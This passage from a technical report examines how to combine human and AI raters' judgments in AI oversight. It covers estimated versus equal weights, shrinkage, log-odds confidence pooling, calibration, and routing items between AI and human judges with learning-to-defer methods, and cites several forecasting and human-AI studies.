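By the same reasoning, the shortcut starts to beat an equal average for the similar judges at about 11 audited items instead of 25. Estimating the covariance as well becomes worthwhile only at about 100 items. But the shortcut is a poor choice for the unequal judges, because it gives the human too much weight however large the audit is. For them, the full formula already does better than the shortcut at 30 audited items.

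### How small the possible gain is

Elliott argued that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gains from weighting are small. Elliott and Liao tested this on a long-running American survey of professional forecasters. They formed all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted economic growth for at least 40 of the same periods. On new data, the equal average beat estimated weights in about half of the groups.

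The forecasters in the survey had similar error variances, and their errors were positively correlated. Elliott and Liao therefore generated random sets of positive correlations, with equal variances, and calculated how much an equal average would lose relative to the optimal weights. It lost less than 5% in the vast majority of cases. For seven forecasters and 100 observations, the formula gives a 6% loss from estimating the weights, which is larger than nearly all of the possible gains. Even with 200 observations, about 90% of the possible gains were too small to justify estimating the weights.

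These findings apply to several human raters from the same pool, or to several AI raters with similar accuracy. They are less useful for deciding how to combine a human's ratings with an AI's, because the assumption of equal variances rules out large gaps in accuracy like the one Xu and colleagues found.

*Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* (Elliott, 2011) gives another reason for small gains, which applies even when the judges differ. Part of the outcome is unpredictable, so every forecast contains the same error. This shared error doesn't change the optimal weights, but it makes them harder to estimate and reduces their percentage advantage over a simple average.

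Elliott simulated three forecasters whose individual errors had variances of 1, 5 and 5, which made the optimal weights 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. When the error shared by all three was small, the equal average did 26% worse than the estimated weights. This disadvantage vanished as the standard deviation of the shared error rose from 1 to 4, and at 7 the equal average did 2.5% better. The estimated weights hardly changed. At a standard deviation of 4, a statistical test still rejected equal weights 36% of the time, although they did no worse than the estimated weights. Strong evidence that one judge deserves more weight than another is therefore not enough to show that a weighted rule will do better.

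In oversight, judges can share errors because of ambiguous questions or popular misconceptions. Random mistakes in the reference answers have the same effect on estimation, because each mistake shifts both judges' measured errors equally. If such errors have a variance of 0.5, the loss from estimating weights for the similar judges rises from 0.82/n to 1.32/n, while the possible gain stays at 0.033. The break-even point therefore rises from 25 audited items to about 40.

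### Is the puzzle avoidable?

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue that equal weights are not as good as they look, partly because the usual statistical tests are too weak to detect real improvements over them. In one simulation, the optimal weight was 0.25. They estimated the weight on half of the observations and used the other half to test whether it forecast better than an equal split. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the improvement less than half the time. Many studies that found no significant difference may therefore have had too little data to detect one.

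A developer would face the same difficulty. With normally distributed errors, even if the optimal weight for the similar judges were known exactly, its advantage over the equal average would reach two standard errors only after about 400 audited items, which is 16 times the break-even number. With between about 25 and 400 items, a developer may therefore be right to use a fitted weight but unable to show that it is better. The weak tests also fit Smith and Wallis's view that the difference is often too small to matter in practice, though a developer who collects millions of ratings might care about a 3% improvement.

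Frazier and colleagues also attribute the puzzle to forecasters' usual practice of fitting each model separately and then choosing the weights. Fitting the models and weights in one step lets each model capture what the others miss. They show that, except in trivial cases, combinations built this way beat equal weights when there is enough data. In an example with daily S&P 500 returns, the puzzle appeared with some models under the two-step method and disappeared under the one-step method.

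This remedy is only partly available in oversight. Nobody can refit a human rater, and a developer who buys access to a finished AI model can't easily retrain it. But a developer who trains its own AI rater could train it to improve the accuracy of the combined human and AI rating, instead of its own accuracy, so that training focuses on the items the humans get wrong. That requires far more labelled items than choosing one weight, because the AI rater has many more parameters to fit.

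### Shrinking the weight towards a simple rule

A developer doesn't have to choose between an estimated weight and an equal one. Shrinkage takes a point in between:

w(shrunk) = s × 1/2 + (1 − s) × ŵ,

where ŵ is the estimated weight and s, between 0 and 1, is the amount of shrinkage. The equal weight misses the optimum by a fixed distance d, while the estimated weight misses it by a random amount with variance V(w*)/(nD). The expected cost of the mixture is therefore

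D × s²d² + (1 − s)² × V(w*)/n.

This is smallest when

s = n₀ / (n₀ + n),

where n₀ is the break-even number of audited items. The equal average then counts as if it were the result of n₀ earlier items. For the similar judges n₀ is 25, so a developer with ten audited items should go 71% of the way to an equal weight, and one with 100 items should go only 20% of the way. At 25 items the best choice is halfway. The expected variance is then 0.83, compared with 0.85 for both the equal average and the estimated weight.

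With the right s, shrinkage does at least as well as either extreme. But calculating n₀ exactly requires the true error statistics, so in practice the developer has to guess it or estimate it from the same audited items. A rough guess does limited damage if the judges are similar. For example, if they are equally accurate, the equal average is optimal. With 25 audited items, setting n₀ to 25 then raises the variance 1% above the optimum, whereas using the estimated weight raises it 4%.

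Shrinking towards the wrong simple rule is a more serious mistake. For the unequal judges, going halfway to an equal average with 25 audited items gives a variance of 1.12, which is worse than using the AI alone. The formula also works for other targets, with the target weight in place of 1/2. Shrinking towards the AI alone (a human weight of zero) gives a variance of 0.98. A developer who already has good reason to think the AI is much more accurate should use the AI alone as the target.

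Tests of shrinkage have had mixed results. In Genre and colleagues' tests, a version of it was among the methods that mostly failed to beat the equal average for growth and unemployment. Elliott and Liao simulated five forecasters with 100 observations. In one case, the optimal rule was to average two of them and drop the other three. The mean squared error was 1.66 for the equal average, 1.64 for shrinkage and 1.56 for estimated weights. In another case, the optimal rule was to drop just one forecaster. The error was 1.28 for both the equal average and shrinkage, and 1.30 for estimated weights. The version of shrinkage in these tests stayed so close to the equal average that it shared most of its strengths and weaknesses.

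As a different compromise, Elliott and Liao propose trying equal averages of different subsets and keeping the one with the best record. This method scored 1.52 in the first case and 1.30 in the second. Qian and colleagues suggest treating the equal average as a candidate alongside the individual forecasts and the more elaborate combinations, then weighting all the candidates by past performance. If the equal average has the best record, the combined forecast moves towards it.

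### When equal weights clearly lose

An equal average does badly when one judge is much less accurate than the other, as with the unequal judges. Qian and colleagues analyse an extreme case, in which one forecast follows the true pattern and the other is a constant. In AI oversight, the equivalent is a rater who gives every answer a 7. Averaging this rater with a good one halves the difference in score between good and bad answers, and adds a quarter of the variance in true quality to the mean squared error. The damage depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the developer only needs to know which of two answers is better, the constant rater does no harm, because the order stays the same. If the developer accepts only answers that score above 8, an answer that deserves a 9 gets an average of 8 and is rejected. A rater who clicks at random can also reverse the order of two answers.

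Equal weights also perform badly when the pool contains near-duplicates. In the cases where averaging did worst in Elliott and Liao's analysis, several forecasters gave almost the same forecast and outweighed the rest. A developer can easily create this situation because adding another AI rater costs little. Suppose the AI in the similar pair is joined by eight near-copies of itself. With equal weights for all ten judges, the human's weight falls to 0.1 and the combined variance rises from 0.85 to 0.91. The developer can prevent this without estimating anything by averaging the AI raters first, then averaging the result with the human's score.

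## Weighting each judge by its confidence

A fixed weight gives a judge the same influence on every item, even if the judge is sure of one answer and guessing at the next. In the earlier voting example, this left the lower-weighted of two votes with no influence. Confidence weighting gives that vote some influence and doesn't need a separate weight for every topic.

### Adding up log-odds

Suppose an AI rater gives a probability of 0.7 that an output is unsafe, while a human is 80% sure that it is safe, or gives a probability of 0.2 that it is unsafe. The AI's odds that the output is unsafe are 7 to 3, and the human's are 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds gives the correct pooled odds, 7 to 12, if half of all outputs are unsafe, both judges' probabilities are accurate, and their errors are independent. The pooled probability is 7/19, or about 0.37, so the verdict is "safe".

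Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Writing logit(p) for log(p / (1 − p)), the rule is

logit(pooled) = logit(p₁) + logit(p₂) + …

Here the sum is 0.85 − 1.39, or −0.54. The formula for each judge's weight is the same as in the optimal vote, but it uses the judge's confidence on this item instead of its average accuracy.

A more cautious version divides the sum by the number of judges, which gives 0.43 in the example. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, calls this version the log-odds mean. The two versions differ more when the judges agree. If both give 0.8, the mean stays at 0.8, while the sum rises to 0.94 because it treats each judge's view as separate evidence.

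If only 10% of outputs are unsafe and both judges have taken this into account, adding their log-odds counts the base rate twice, so the developer has to subtract the base rate's log-odds once. This raises the pooled probability that the output is unsafe from 0.37 to 0.84. Although the human's 0.2 is below 0.5, it is twice the base rate, so both judges have found some reason for suspicion.

With two judges and a cut-off of 0.5, the unfitted rules (the log-odds sum, the log-odds mean and a plain average of the probabilities) all side with the more confident judge. They can give different verdicts when the cut-off is different or there are more judges. If an AI gives 0.99 and two humans give 0.2 each, the plain average is 0.46 but the log-odds sum gives 0.86. If the AI had given 0.9, the sum would give only 0.36. Small differences in probability near 0 or 1 have a large effect on log-odds,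 so an overconfident judge can badly distort the result.

### Evidence that both judges share

Adding log-odds counts the same evidence more than once when the judges share it. Suppose a human and an AI read the same search result, which makes it 80% likely that an output is unsafe, and neither knows anything else. Each gives a probability of 0.8, and adding their log-odds gives 0.94, although the evidence supports only 0.8.

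A developer can correct for this by multiplying the sum by a slope fitted on audited items. In this example the right slope is 1/2. For n equally good judges whose evidence has normally distributed errors with correlation ρ, it is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is the effective number of votes divided by the actual number. With two judges and a correlation of 0.5, the slope is 2/3, and two probabilities of 0.8 pool to 0.86.

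With two judges and a cut-off of 0.5, a single shared slope can change the pooled probability but never the verdict. Changing the verdict requires a separate slope for each judge. If humans who say they are 80% sure are right only 65% of the time, the human's log-odds in the opening example should shrink from −1.39 to −0.62. This raises the pooled probability of "unsafe" from 0.37 to 0.56, which changes the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe".

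A model with a separate slope for each judge and one intercept has three parameters for two judges and ten for nine. The usual measure of error here is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is 0.69 when that probability is 50%. In large samples, each fitted parameter raises the expected log loss on new items by about 1/(2n), where n is the number of audited items. With 50 audited items, three parameters add about 0.03 and ten add about 0.10.

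### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties of a judge's confidence matter: calibration, meaning the judge is right as often as its stated confidence implies, and discrimination, meaning it is more confident when right than when wrong. A judge can have either property without the other.

Suppose one judge, Anna, always says she is 70% confident and is right 70% of the time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is no help in deciding which items to give her more weight on. Another judge, Ben, says he is 99% confident on half of the items and gets 90% of those right. He says he is 90% confident on the other half and gets only 50% of those right. Ben is also right 70% of the time overall and is badly overconfident, but his confidence shows which of his answers are more likely to be right.

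The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Anna's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, and Ben's is 0.74.

If Anna and Ben err independently and the developer uses their stated confidence as is, Ben wins every disagreement and the pair is right 70% of the time. If the developer first corrects Ben's 99% to 90% and his 90% to 50%, Ben decides the first half of the items, Anna decides the second half, and the pair is right 80% of the time. Two judges like Anna would stay at 70%, because their confidence needs no correction.

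### Where an AI rater's confidence comes from

A developer can ask a model how confident it is. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on eight classification tasks by sampling GPT-4.1-nano 16 times per question. Weighting each sample by its stated confidence gave better results than a majority vote, and a score from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. The majority vote used a prompt that didn't ask about confidence, so the different prompt may explain part of the gain. According to the study, the result shows only that stated confidence ranks answers usefully, not that it is calibrated.

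Another measure of a model's confidence is the share of its repeated samples that agree, but this isn't the probability that the answer is right. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that when mistakes are random noise, the share of judges who agree understates the majority's chance of being right. If a model's samples were independent and each was right 65% of the time, a split of 13 to 7 would make the majority answer 98% likely to be right. But real samples have the model's misconceptions in common, so the share that agree can also be far higher than the chance that the answer is right.

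A third source of confidence estimates is the model's internal workings. The simplest estimate is the probability the model assigns to its own verdict. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), this probability for the AI judge Jev had an AUROC of 0.84 and 0.74 on two answer-checking tasks, but only 0.68 when Jev chose the better of two responses. A developer with access to a model's internal activity can also train a probe to predict whether an answer is right, similar to the probes Gorbett and colleagues used to read verdicts. The developer needs labelled items to train the probe, and a different set to test it fairly.

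### Correcting the confidence scale

Platt scaling corrects a judge's confidence with a slope and an intercept:

logit(corrected) = a × logit(stated) + b.

Rescaling a judge's confidence on the log-odds scale, with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of zero, turns a stated 95% into 81%. This method needs few audited items because it fits only the slope and intercept, but it can't correct a judge who is overconfident at 60%, underconfident at 75% and overconfident again at 95%.

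Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the audited items by confidence, finds the share of right answers at each level, and merges neighbouring levels wherever higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. If a judge is right on 8 of 10 items at 70% confidence and on 6 of 10 at 80%, both levels are corrected to their pooled accuracy of 70%. The corrected values never fall as confidence rises, but with few items the points where they rise, and by how much, are largely due to chance. Neither method can make a judge's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones if it doesn't already, so a judge who always says 70% will still have a single corrected value.

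A developer can apply the same corrections to a whole pool of judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) did this with panels of AI judges that compared pairs of answers. It found that weak judges were worth keeping after calibration, although dropping them could improve accuracy without it. On one benchmark with 174 judges and 1,865 pairs, the calibrated log loss was 0.006 with all the judges and 0.013 with only the five most accurate. Losses this low mean that the pools were almost always correct and confident, so the advantage may not carry over to harder tasks.

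### Pairs of people

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) reports the best-known experiments on confidence weighting. Pairs of participants briefly saw two displays, one of which contained a slightly brighter target. Each person chose the display they thought contained the target, and if they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how steeply their choices changed with the contrast of the target.

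In 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivity, joint decisions were better than the better member's own. Another 14 pairs could share only their choices, and they showed no such advantage even though they learned the right answer after each trial. A further 11 pairs could talk but never learned the right answer, and they still did better together. The pairs therefore seemed to gain from sharing how sure they were on each trial, not from learning who was usually right.

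The results fitted a model in which the pair gives both members' confidence equal weight. If their sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity is

(s₁ + s₂) / √2.

The pair's predicted sensitivity exceeds the better member's only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better member's. In a second experiment, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added noise to one member's display. Pairs lost their advantage, and most pairs with a sensitivity ratio below about 0.4 did worse than their better member alone.

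The loss comes from the equal weights. Multiplying each person's confidence signal by that person's sensitivity before adding them would give a joint sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below the better member's sensitivity. This requires knowing each person's sensitivity, which can be estimated by fitting a separate slope for each judge. *Does interaction matter?* similarly found that automatically choosing the more confident person's answer was as accurate as discussion when two people were about equally reliable, but less accurate when they weren't.

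The 41% limit implies a rough minimum accuracy for human raters. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. At that accuracy, and if human and AI errors are independent, equal-weight confidence sharing improves on the AI alone only if the human is right more than about 68% of the time. Individual raters in the experiment were right 75.1% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the human minimum rises to about 83%.

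*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) showed that two people don't need to meet for their combined answers to beat those of the better one. Koriat had 38 people do Bahrami's task alone and rate their confidence, then paired their results and took the more confident person's answer on each trial. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Taking the most confident person's answer from groups of three raised accuracy to 71.9%.

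The method failed on questions that most people got wrong. In two tasks about comparing lines and shapes, Koriat separated the questions most people got right from those most people got wrong.

| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better member of the pair | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| More confident member on each item | 85.9% | 19.9% |

Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident in popular answers, whether or not those answers are right. For example, someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia tends to be more confident than someone who correctly says Canberra. On these figures, following the more confident person improves overall accuracy only if the popular answer is wrong on fewer than about a third of the items. A developer can't identify those items without reference answers.

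Koriat also had people repeat the tasks a week later and compared each person's two answers. On items where the majority was right, the more confident of a person's two answers was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the less confident one, compared with 6.6 points between two different people. The same person's answers correlated at 0.63, and two different people's at 0.02. Choosing the more confident of repeated samples from one AI model probably also helps less than choosing between different judges.

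Some people are also habitually more confident than others, so Koriat first put everyone's ratings on a common scale. More recent evidence suggests that this matters most when only the ratings are available, as is the case for a formula that combines them. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) gave general knowledge questions to 105 pairs. Partners whose confidence became more alike gained more accuracy when they saw only each other's answers and numerical ratings, but not when they talked.

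### People and machines

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested when a human and a machine make a better pair than two humans or two machines. This differs from testing whether a pair beats its better member. They collected 28,997 human classifications of 4,800 images, with four levels of visual noise and 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while five image classifiers gave a probability for every category. A statistical model learned from images with known labels how to combine the human classifications and confidence ratings with the classifiers' probabilities.

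The correlation between human and machine confidence signals was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two humans or two machines. This lower correlation helped mixed pairs, but they beat the other pairs only when the human and the machine were similarly accurate. Calculations showed that if the correlation were zero, mixed pairs would win across a wider range of accuracy differences, but that range would still be limited.

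Steyvers and colleagues also measured what each kind of confidence contributed to the mixed pairs' accuracy.

| Confidence used | Least noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Human only | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Machine only | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Both | 92.7% | 72.2% |

Machine confidence helped more, probably because it covered all 16 categories, while the human rating covered only the chosen one. Correcting for each judge's usual mistakes on particular categories raised the bottom row to 93.3% and 74.8%, though this requires fitting more parameters.

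In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced this model with a logistic regression that has an intercept and one weight per judge. Each judge's input is its confidence, positive if it chose the first option and negative if it chose the second. They tested the regression on BrainBench, in which a judge sees two versions of a neuroscience abstract and picks the one with the real results. The data contained 503 answers from 171 experts on 100 abstracts, and answers from three Llama 2 models. Each Llama model chose the version it found less surprising, and its confidence was the difference in surprise between the two.

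Adding a human improved every model and every combination of models, even though the models were slightly more accurate than the human experts. When Yáñez and colleagues set every confidence to 1 and refitted the weights, teams with a human were no longer reliably better than teams without one. The voting example predicts this result for a team of one human and one model.

On the noisiest images that Yáñez and colleagues used from the earlier study, removing confidence made no difference to human-machine teams and slightly helped teams of machines. They attribute this to the classifiers, which gave very high probabilities to most of their answers. The way the regression used those probabilities may also have mattered, because 0.95 and 0.999 are almost the same on a plain scale but have log-odds of 2.9 and 6.9.

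Both studies used "calibrated" or "confidence" for signals that rise with accuracy, which this report calls discrimination. The fitted weights adjust for the scale of these signals. The systems in both studies were fairly weak by current standards, and Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models close to human accuracy because a human can add little to a far more accurate one.

Judges can express confidence by ranking their answers instead of giving a number. In the medical study mentioned earlier, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), doctors and five language models each gave a ranked list of diagnoses. A first choice scored 1, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3, and each score was multiplied by a weight for the judge's past accuracy. Many doctors had seen only a few cases, so all doctors shared one weight. Adding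 a single doctor improved the results for every model. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor had included it 30–38% of the time.

### Comparisons with an equal-weight pool

Fitted slopes can improve forecasts when every judge already gives a probability. In Douven's study, 15 language models predicted the outcomes of prediction-market questions. A logistic regression fitted on 160 older questions made more accurate forecasts on 94 newer ones than any single model, a plain average, a median or the log-odds mean. All of these methods used the same probabilities, so the improvement came from the fitted weights, not from confidence itself. The result is better than the forecasting record would suggest for a regression that fits 15 weights and an intercept to 160 questions, though this one also penalised large weights, which is a form of shrinkage.

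Tests of fixed reliability weights, which ignore confidence on individual items, give a rough idea of how much weighting might help. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), an equal-weight pool of small language models answered 71.4% of questions correctly, and the best single model answered 75.0%. A weighted pool beat that model by 1.9 percentage points. About four-fifths of this margin came from maths questions, on which the best overall model did poorly and the equal-weight pool did nearly as well as the weighted one. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025) compared AI ratings of offensive content with human labels on 936 samples. The rank correlation was 0.568 with reliability weights, 0.559 for a single model and 0.536 for an equal average. The average errors were almost the same, at 1.383, 1.388 and 1.389 respectively.

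### What calibration cannot guarantee

Following the more confident judge isn't always safe, even when both judges are calibrated. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider any fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict. They prove that unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge, it is less accurate than the least accurate judge in some situations.

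The opening example shows why. The AI gave 0.7, the human gave 0.2 and the pool's verdict was "safe". Now imagine 38 outputs like these:

| Outputs | Truth | AI's probability of unsafe | Human's probability of unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Unsafe | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Safe | 0.7 | 0 |
| 28 | Safe | 0 | 0.2 |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated. The AI gives 0.7 to ten outputs, of which seven are unsafe, and the human gives 0.2 to 35 outputs, of which seven are unsafe. When the AI gives 0.7 and the human gives 0.2, the pool puts the probability of "unsafe" at 0.37, but the true probability is 1. The pool therefore passes all seven unsafe outputs and is right on 31 of the 38, the same as the human alone, while the AI alone is right on 35.

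So far the pool only ties with the worse judge. If we add another 38 outputs with the judges' roles swapped, each judge is right on 66 of the 76, while the pool is right on 62. Peng and colleagues prove their result the same way. For each judge that a rule sometimes overrules, they construct a set of items on which the rule does worse than that judge and no better than the others. If the rule overrules each judge at least sometimes, it does worse than every judge on a mix of these sets.

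The theorem rules out a guarantee based on calibration alone, but it doesn't show that pooling usually fails. The example is contrived, because the two judges' blind spots overlap on exactly the unsafe outputs. If the judges' errors were independent, adding log-odds would be the best possible rule. A developer can also use audited items to learn how the errors are related, and would soon find that this combination of 0.7 and 0.2 indicates an unsafe output.

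The result also applies only to counts of right and wrong verdicts. When the goal is low squared error in the probabilities, a plain average is never worse than the worst judge. The proof doesn't cover questions with more than two answers.

Peng and colleagues point out one exception that doesn't require knowing how the judges' errors are related. One judge can decide every case except those where another is completely certain, because a calibrated judge who gives a probability of 0 or 1 is never wrong. This suggests giving one judge the main role and asking the other only to correct obvious errors. For example, a human might overrule an AI rater that has approved a sentence contradicting its source.

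Being 95% sure isn't enough for the guarantee, because the cases where a judge disagrees with another good judge may be the ones it gets wrong. But in practice a developer doesn't need certainty. On a yes-or-no question, letting a second judge overrule the main one improves accuracy whenever the second judge is right in more than half of the cases where it overrules. The developer can check this by auditing a random sample of those cases.

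## Routing each item to one judge

When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, any combined verdict has to match one of them. Routing makes that choice directly, using a rule to pick one judge for each item and taking only that judge's verdict. This can also save money, because a rule based only on the AI's confidence needs human ratings just for the items it sends to humans.

The simplest router is the threshold rule, which uses the AI's verdict if the AI's confidence is above a threshold T and the humans' verdict otherwise. T is the only number the developer has to fit. The rule always uses the AI when T is 0 and always uses the humans when T is 1.

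### What a router can gain

A router improves on the AI by sending humans items that the AI got wrong and they get right. It also does damage whenever it sends them items that only the AI got right. The other items don't matter, because both judges are right or both are wrong. So

router's accuracy = AI's accuracy + corrections accepted − correct AI answers overridden,

with each term as a share of all items. The corrections can't exceed the opportunity (the share of items where only the humans are right), and the overrides can't exceed the risk (the share where only the AI is right). These are the figures for the human committees and Sonnet in the study by Shi and colleagues:

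| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The oracle, which picks a correct judge whenever there is one, is right in every cell except the bottom right, where both judges are wrong. If b is the share of items where both judges are right, the AI's accuracy is b + risk, the humans' is b + opportunity, and the oracle's is b + opportunity + risk. The oracle therefore beats the better judge by the smaller of opportunity and risk, here 12.7 percentage points. If one judge gets right nearly every item the other does, a perfect router gains almost nothing over the better judge.

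Real routers gain much less. Suppose a router sends the humans 60% of the items in the opportunity cell and 40% of those in the risk cell. Its accuracy is 65.3 + 7.6 − 6.2 = 66.7%, a gain of 1.4 points out of a possible 12.7.

Some of the oracle's gain may also be luck, which no router can reproduce. If two judges answer yes-or-no questions by tossing separate coins, the opportunity and the risk are both 25% and the oracle is right 75% of the time. But no router could do better than 50%, because nothing about an item indicates which judge's coin will give the right answer. A large opportunity is therefore necessary for routing to work well, but not sufficient.

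### Learning to defer

A threshold on the AI's confidence ignores how good the humans are at the items it sends them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which a model accounts for the human's accuracy when learning which cases to hand over. Their example is a model that is bad at detecting a type of melanoma without pigment. A model that defers based only on its own confidence would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer anyway. Madras and colleagues also proved that the human's accuracy can safely be ignored when the human's expected loss is the same on every case.

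Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the optimal rule. If x is everything the model can see about an item, the model should defer when

P(human is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x).

If asking the human has a cost, the developer subtracts it from the left side. The threshold rule is optimal if the AI is calibrated and the humans are equally accurate on all items. T should then equal the humans' accuracy.

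Mozannar and Sontag's method for learning this rule adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct answer and, if the human got the item right, to "defer". Suppose that on some kind of item, the model's best answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and the human has a 0.8 chance. After ideal training, the model gives its best answer a probability of 0.7/1.8, or 0.39, and "defer" a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. It therefore defers, as the optimal rule requires.

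Training the model and the router together can work better than adding a router to a finished model. In Mozannar and Sontag's illustration, a human is perfect on the larger of two groups of items, and the model is too simple to handle both groups. A model trained alone does badly on both because it is fitted to both, but a model trained with the router can be fitted to the smaller group, with the rest left to the human.

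### Does the human stay the same?

Both papers assume that the way the human makes decisions doesn't change. Madras and colleagues call the decision-maker a "fixed, unknown black-box", and Mozannar and Sontag treat the human's past decisions as a reliable guide to future ones.

One problem is that people get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their router therefore uses the human's recent record. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models how accuracy falls as the workload grows. A router that relies on recent results can estimate the human's current accuracy only from items that it sent to the human and that somebody later checked.

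Routing can also change how people behave. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 people wildlife photographs that an AI had deferred on and asked whether an animal was present. People were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the AI, and 61.9% when told that it had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who knew about the deferral inferred that the photographs were difficult and concentrated harder. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy, mainly because wrong predictions misled people more than right ones helped them.

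Telling people that the AI has deferred doesn't always help. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors. A developer's estimate of human accuracy from ordinary ratings may therefore be wrong once people know they are seeing only the items the AI found hard.

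### A test on fact-checking

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues is a realistic test of the threshold rule. A program first discarded the AI rater's badly formatted samples, leaving an average of 33 out of 50. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining samples that agreed with its final verdict. Because the verdict was always "accurate" or "inaccurate", confidence ranged from 0.5 to 1.

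With T set to 0.62, the humans decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with confidence up to 0.62 | Other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.3% |
| Human committees | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |
| Threshold rule | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92.3% |

The router beat both judges, so it achieved complementarity. Its gain over the AI was 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 percentage points, about 30 sentences. An appendix to the paper gives the committees' overall accuracy as 84.7%, which would bring them closer to the AI but wouldn't change the router's gain over the AI.

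These results also show why average human accuracy is a poor guide to the threshold. People, too, found the sentences on which the AI had low confidence harder, so their accuracy on those sentences was well below their average. The router beat the AI only at thresholds below 0.74, but because the AI was fairly well calibrated, setting T from the committees' average accuracy of 80.6% would have put it at about 0.81.

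The humans in this first wave rated every sentence without AI help, and the researchers applied the threshold afterwards. Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which its confidence was low, trying nine kinds of assistance with a separate group of raters for each. On the 280 sentences, individual raters were right 67.3% of the time without help. Only one kind of assistance significantly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. It showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict.

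The difference came from the sentences the AI got wrong. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict along with the evidence did very well when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. With the evidence alone, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI got right and did not change significantly on those it got wrong (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it). The quotations could still be useful when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

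A larger experiment then collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to form committees. These committees were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the router's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may be due to practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later wave, experienced raters did about as well without the evidence as with it.

### Choosing the threshold on the test items

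Jain and colleagues chose T = 0.62 because it was among the most accurate thresholds on the same 1,918 sentences they used to report the result, which they acknowledge is a key limitation. Some of the measured accuracy is probably luck, as it is when a weight is tested on the items used to fit it.

By a rough calculation, luck alone could give the router an average apparent gain of about 13 sentences, or 0.7 percentage points. Suppose the humans and the AI were equally accurate on all 611 sentences with confidence up to 0.75, so that routing had no real benefit. If their errors were also independent and they were about as accurate as on the 280 routed sentences, exactly one of them would be right on about 45% of the 611. The router's apparent gain would then go up and down at random as T rises, and the developer picks the T with the highest gain.

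The actual gain was about 30 sentences. Under the same assumptions, luck alone would produce a gain at least that large about 7% of the time. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.012 suggests, because that test assumes the researchers fixed the threshold in advance.

Later ratings of the same sentences further support the result. The evidence-assisted committees got about 67 more of the 280 sentences right than the AI did, far more than luck in choosing T would produce. With fresh unassisted ratings from the later wave, a threshold of 0.62 gave 90.3%, compared with 90.4% for the best threshold in that wave. These checks are only partial because the AI's verdicts and confidence were the same each time, so new human ratings wouldn't reveal whether the AI happened to do unusually badly on those 280 sentences.

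A slightly wrong threshold reduces accuracy only a little. Suppose a calibrated AI's confidence is evenly distributed between 0.5 and 1, and the humans are right on 72% of items at every confidence level. The AI alone is right 75% of the time. Sending items below the best threshold, 0.72, to the humans raises this to 79.8%. Thresholds of 0.62 and 0.82 both give 78.8%, and any threshold between 0.5 and 0.94 beats the AI alone. The loss is small because the AI and the humans are about equally accurate on items near the best threshold.

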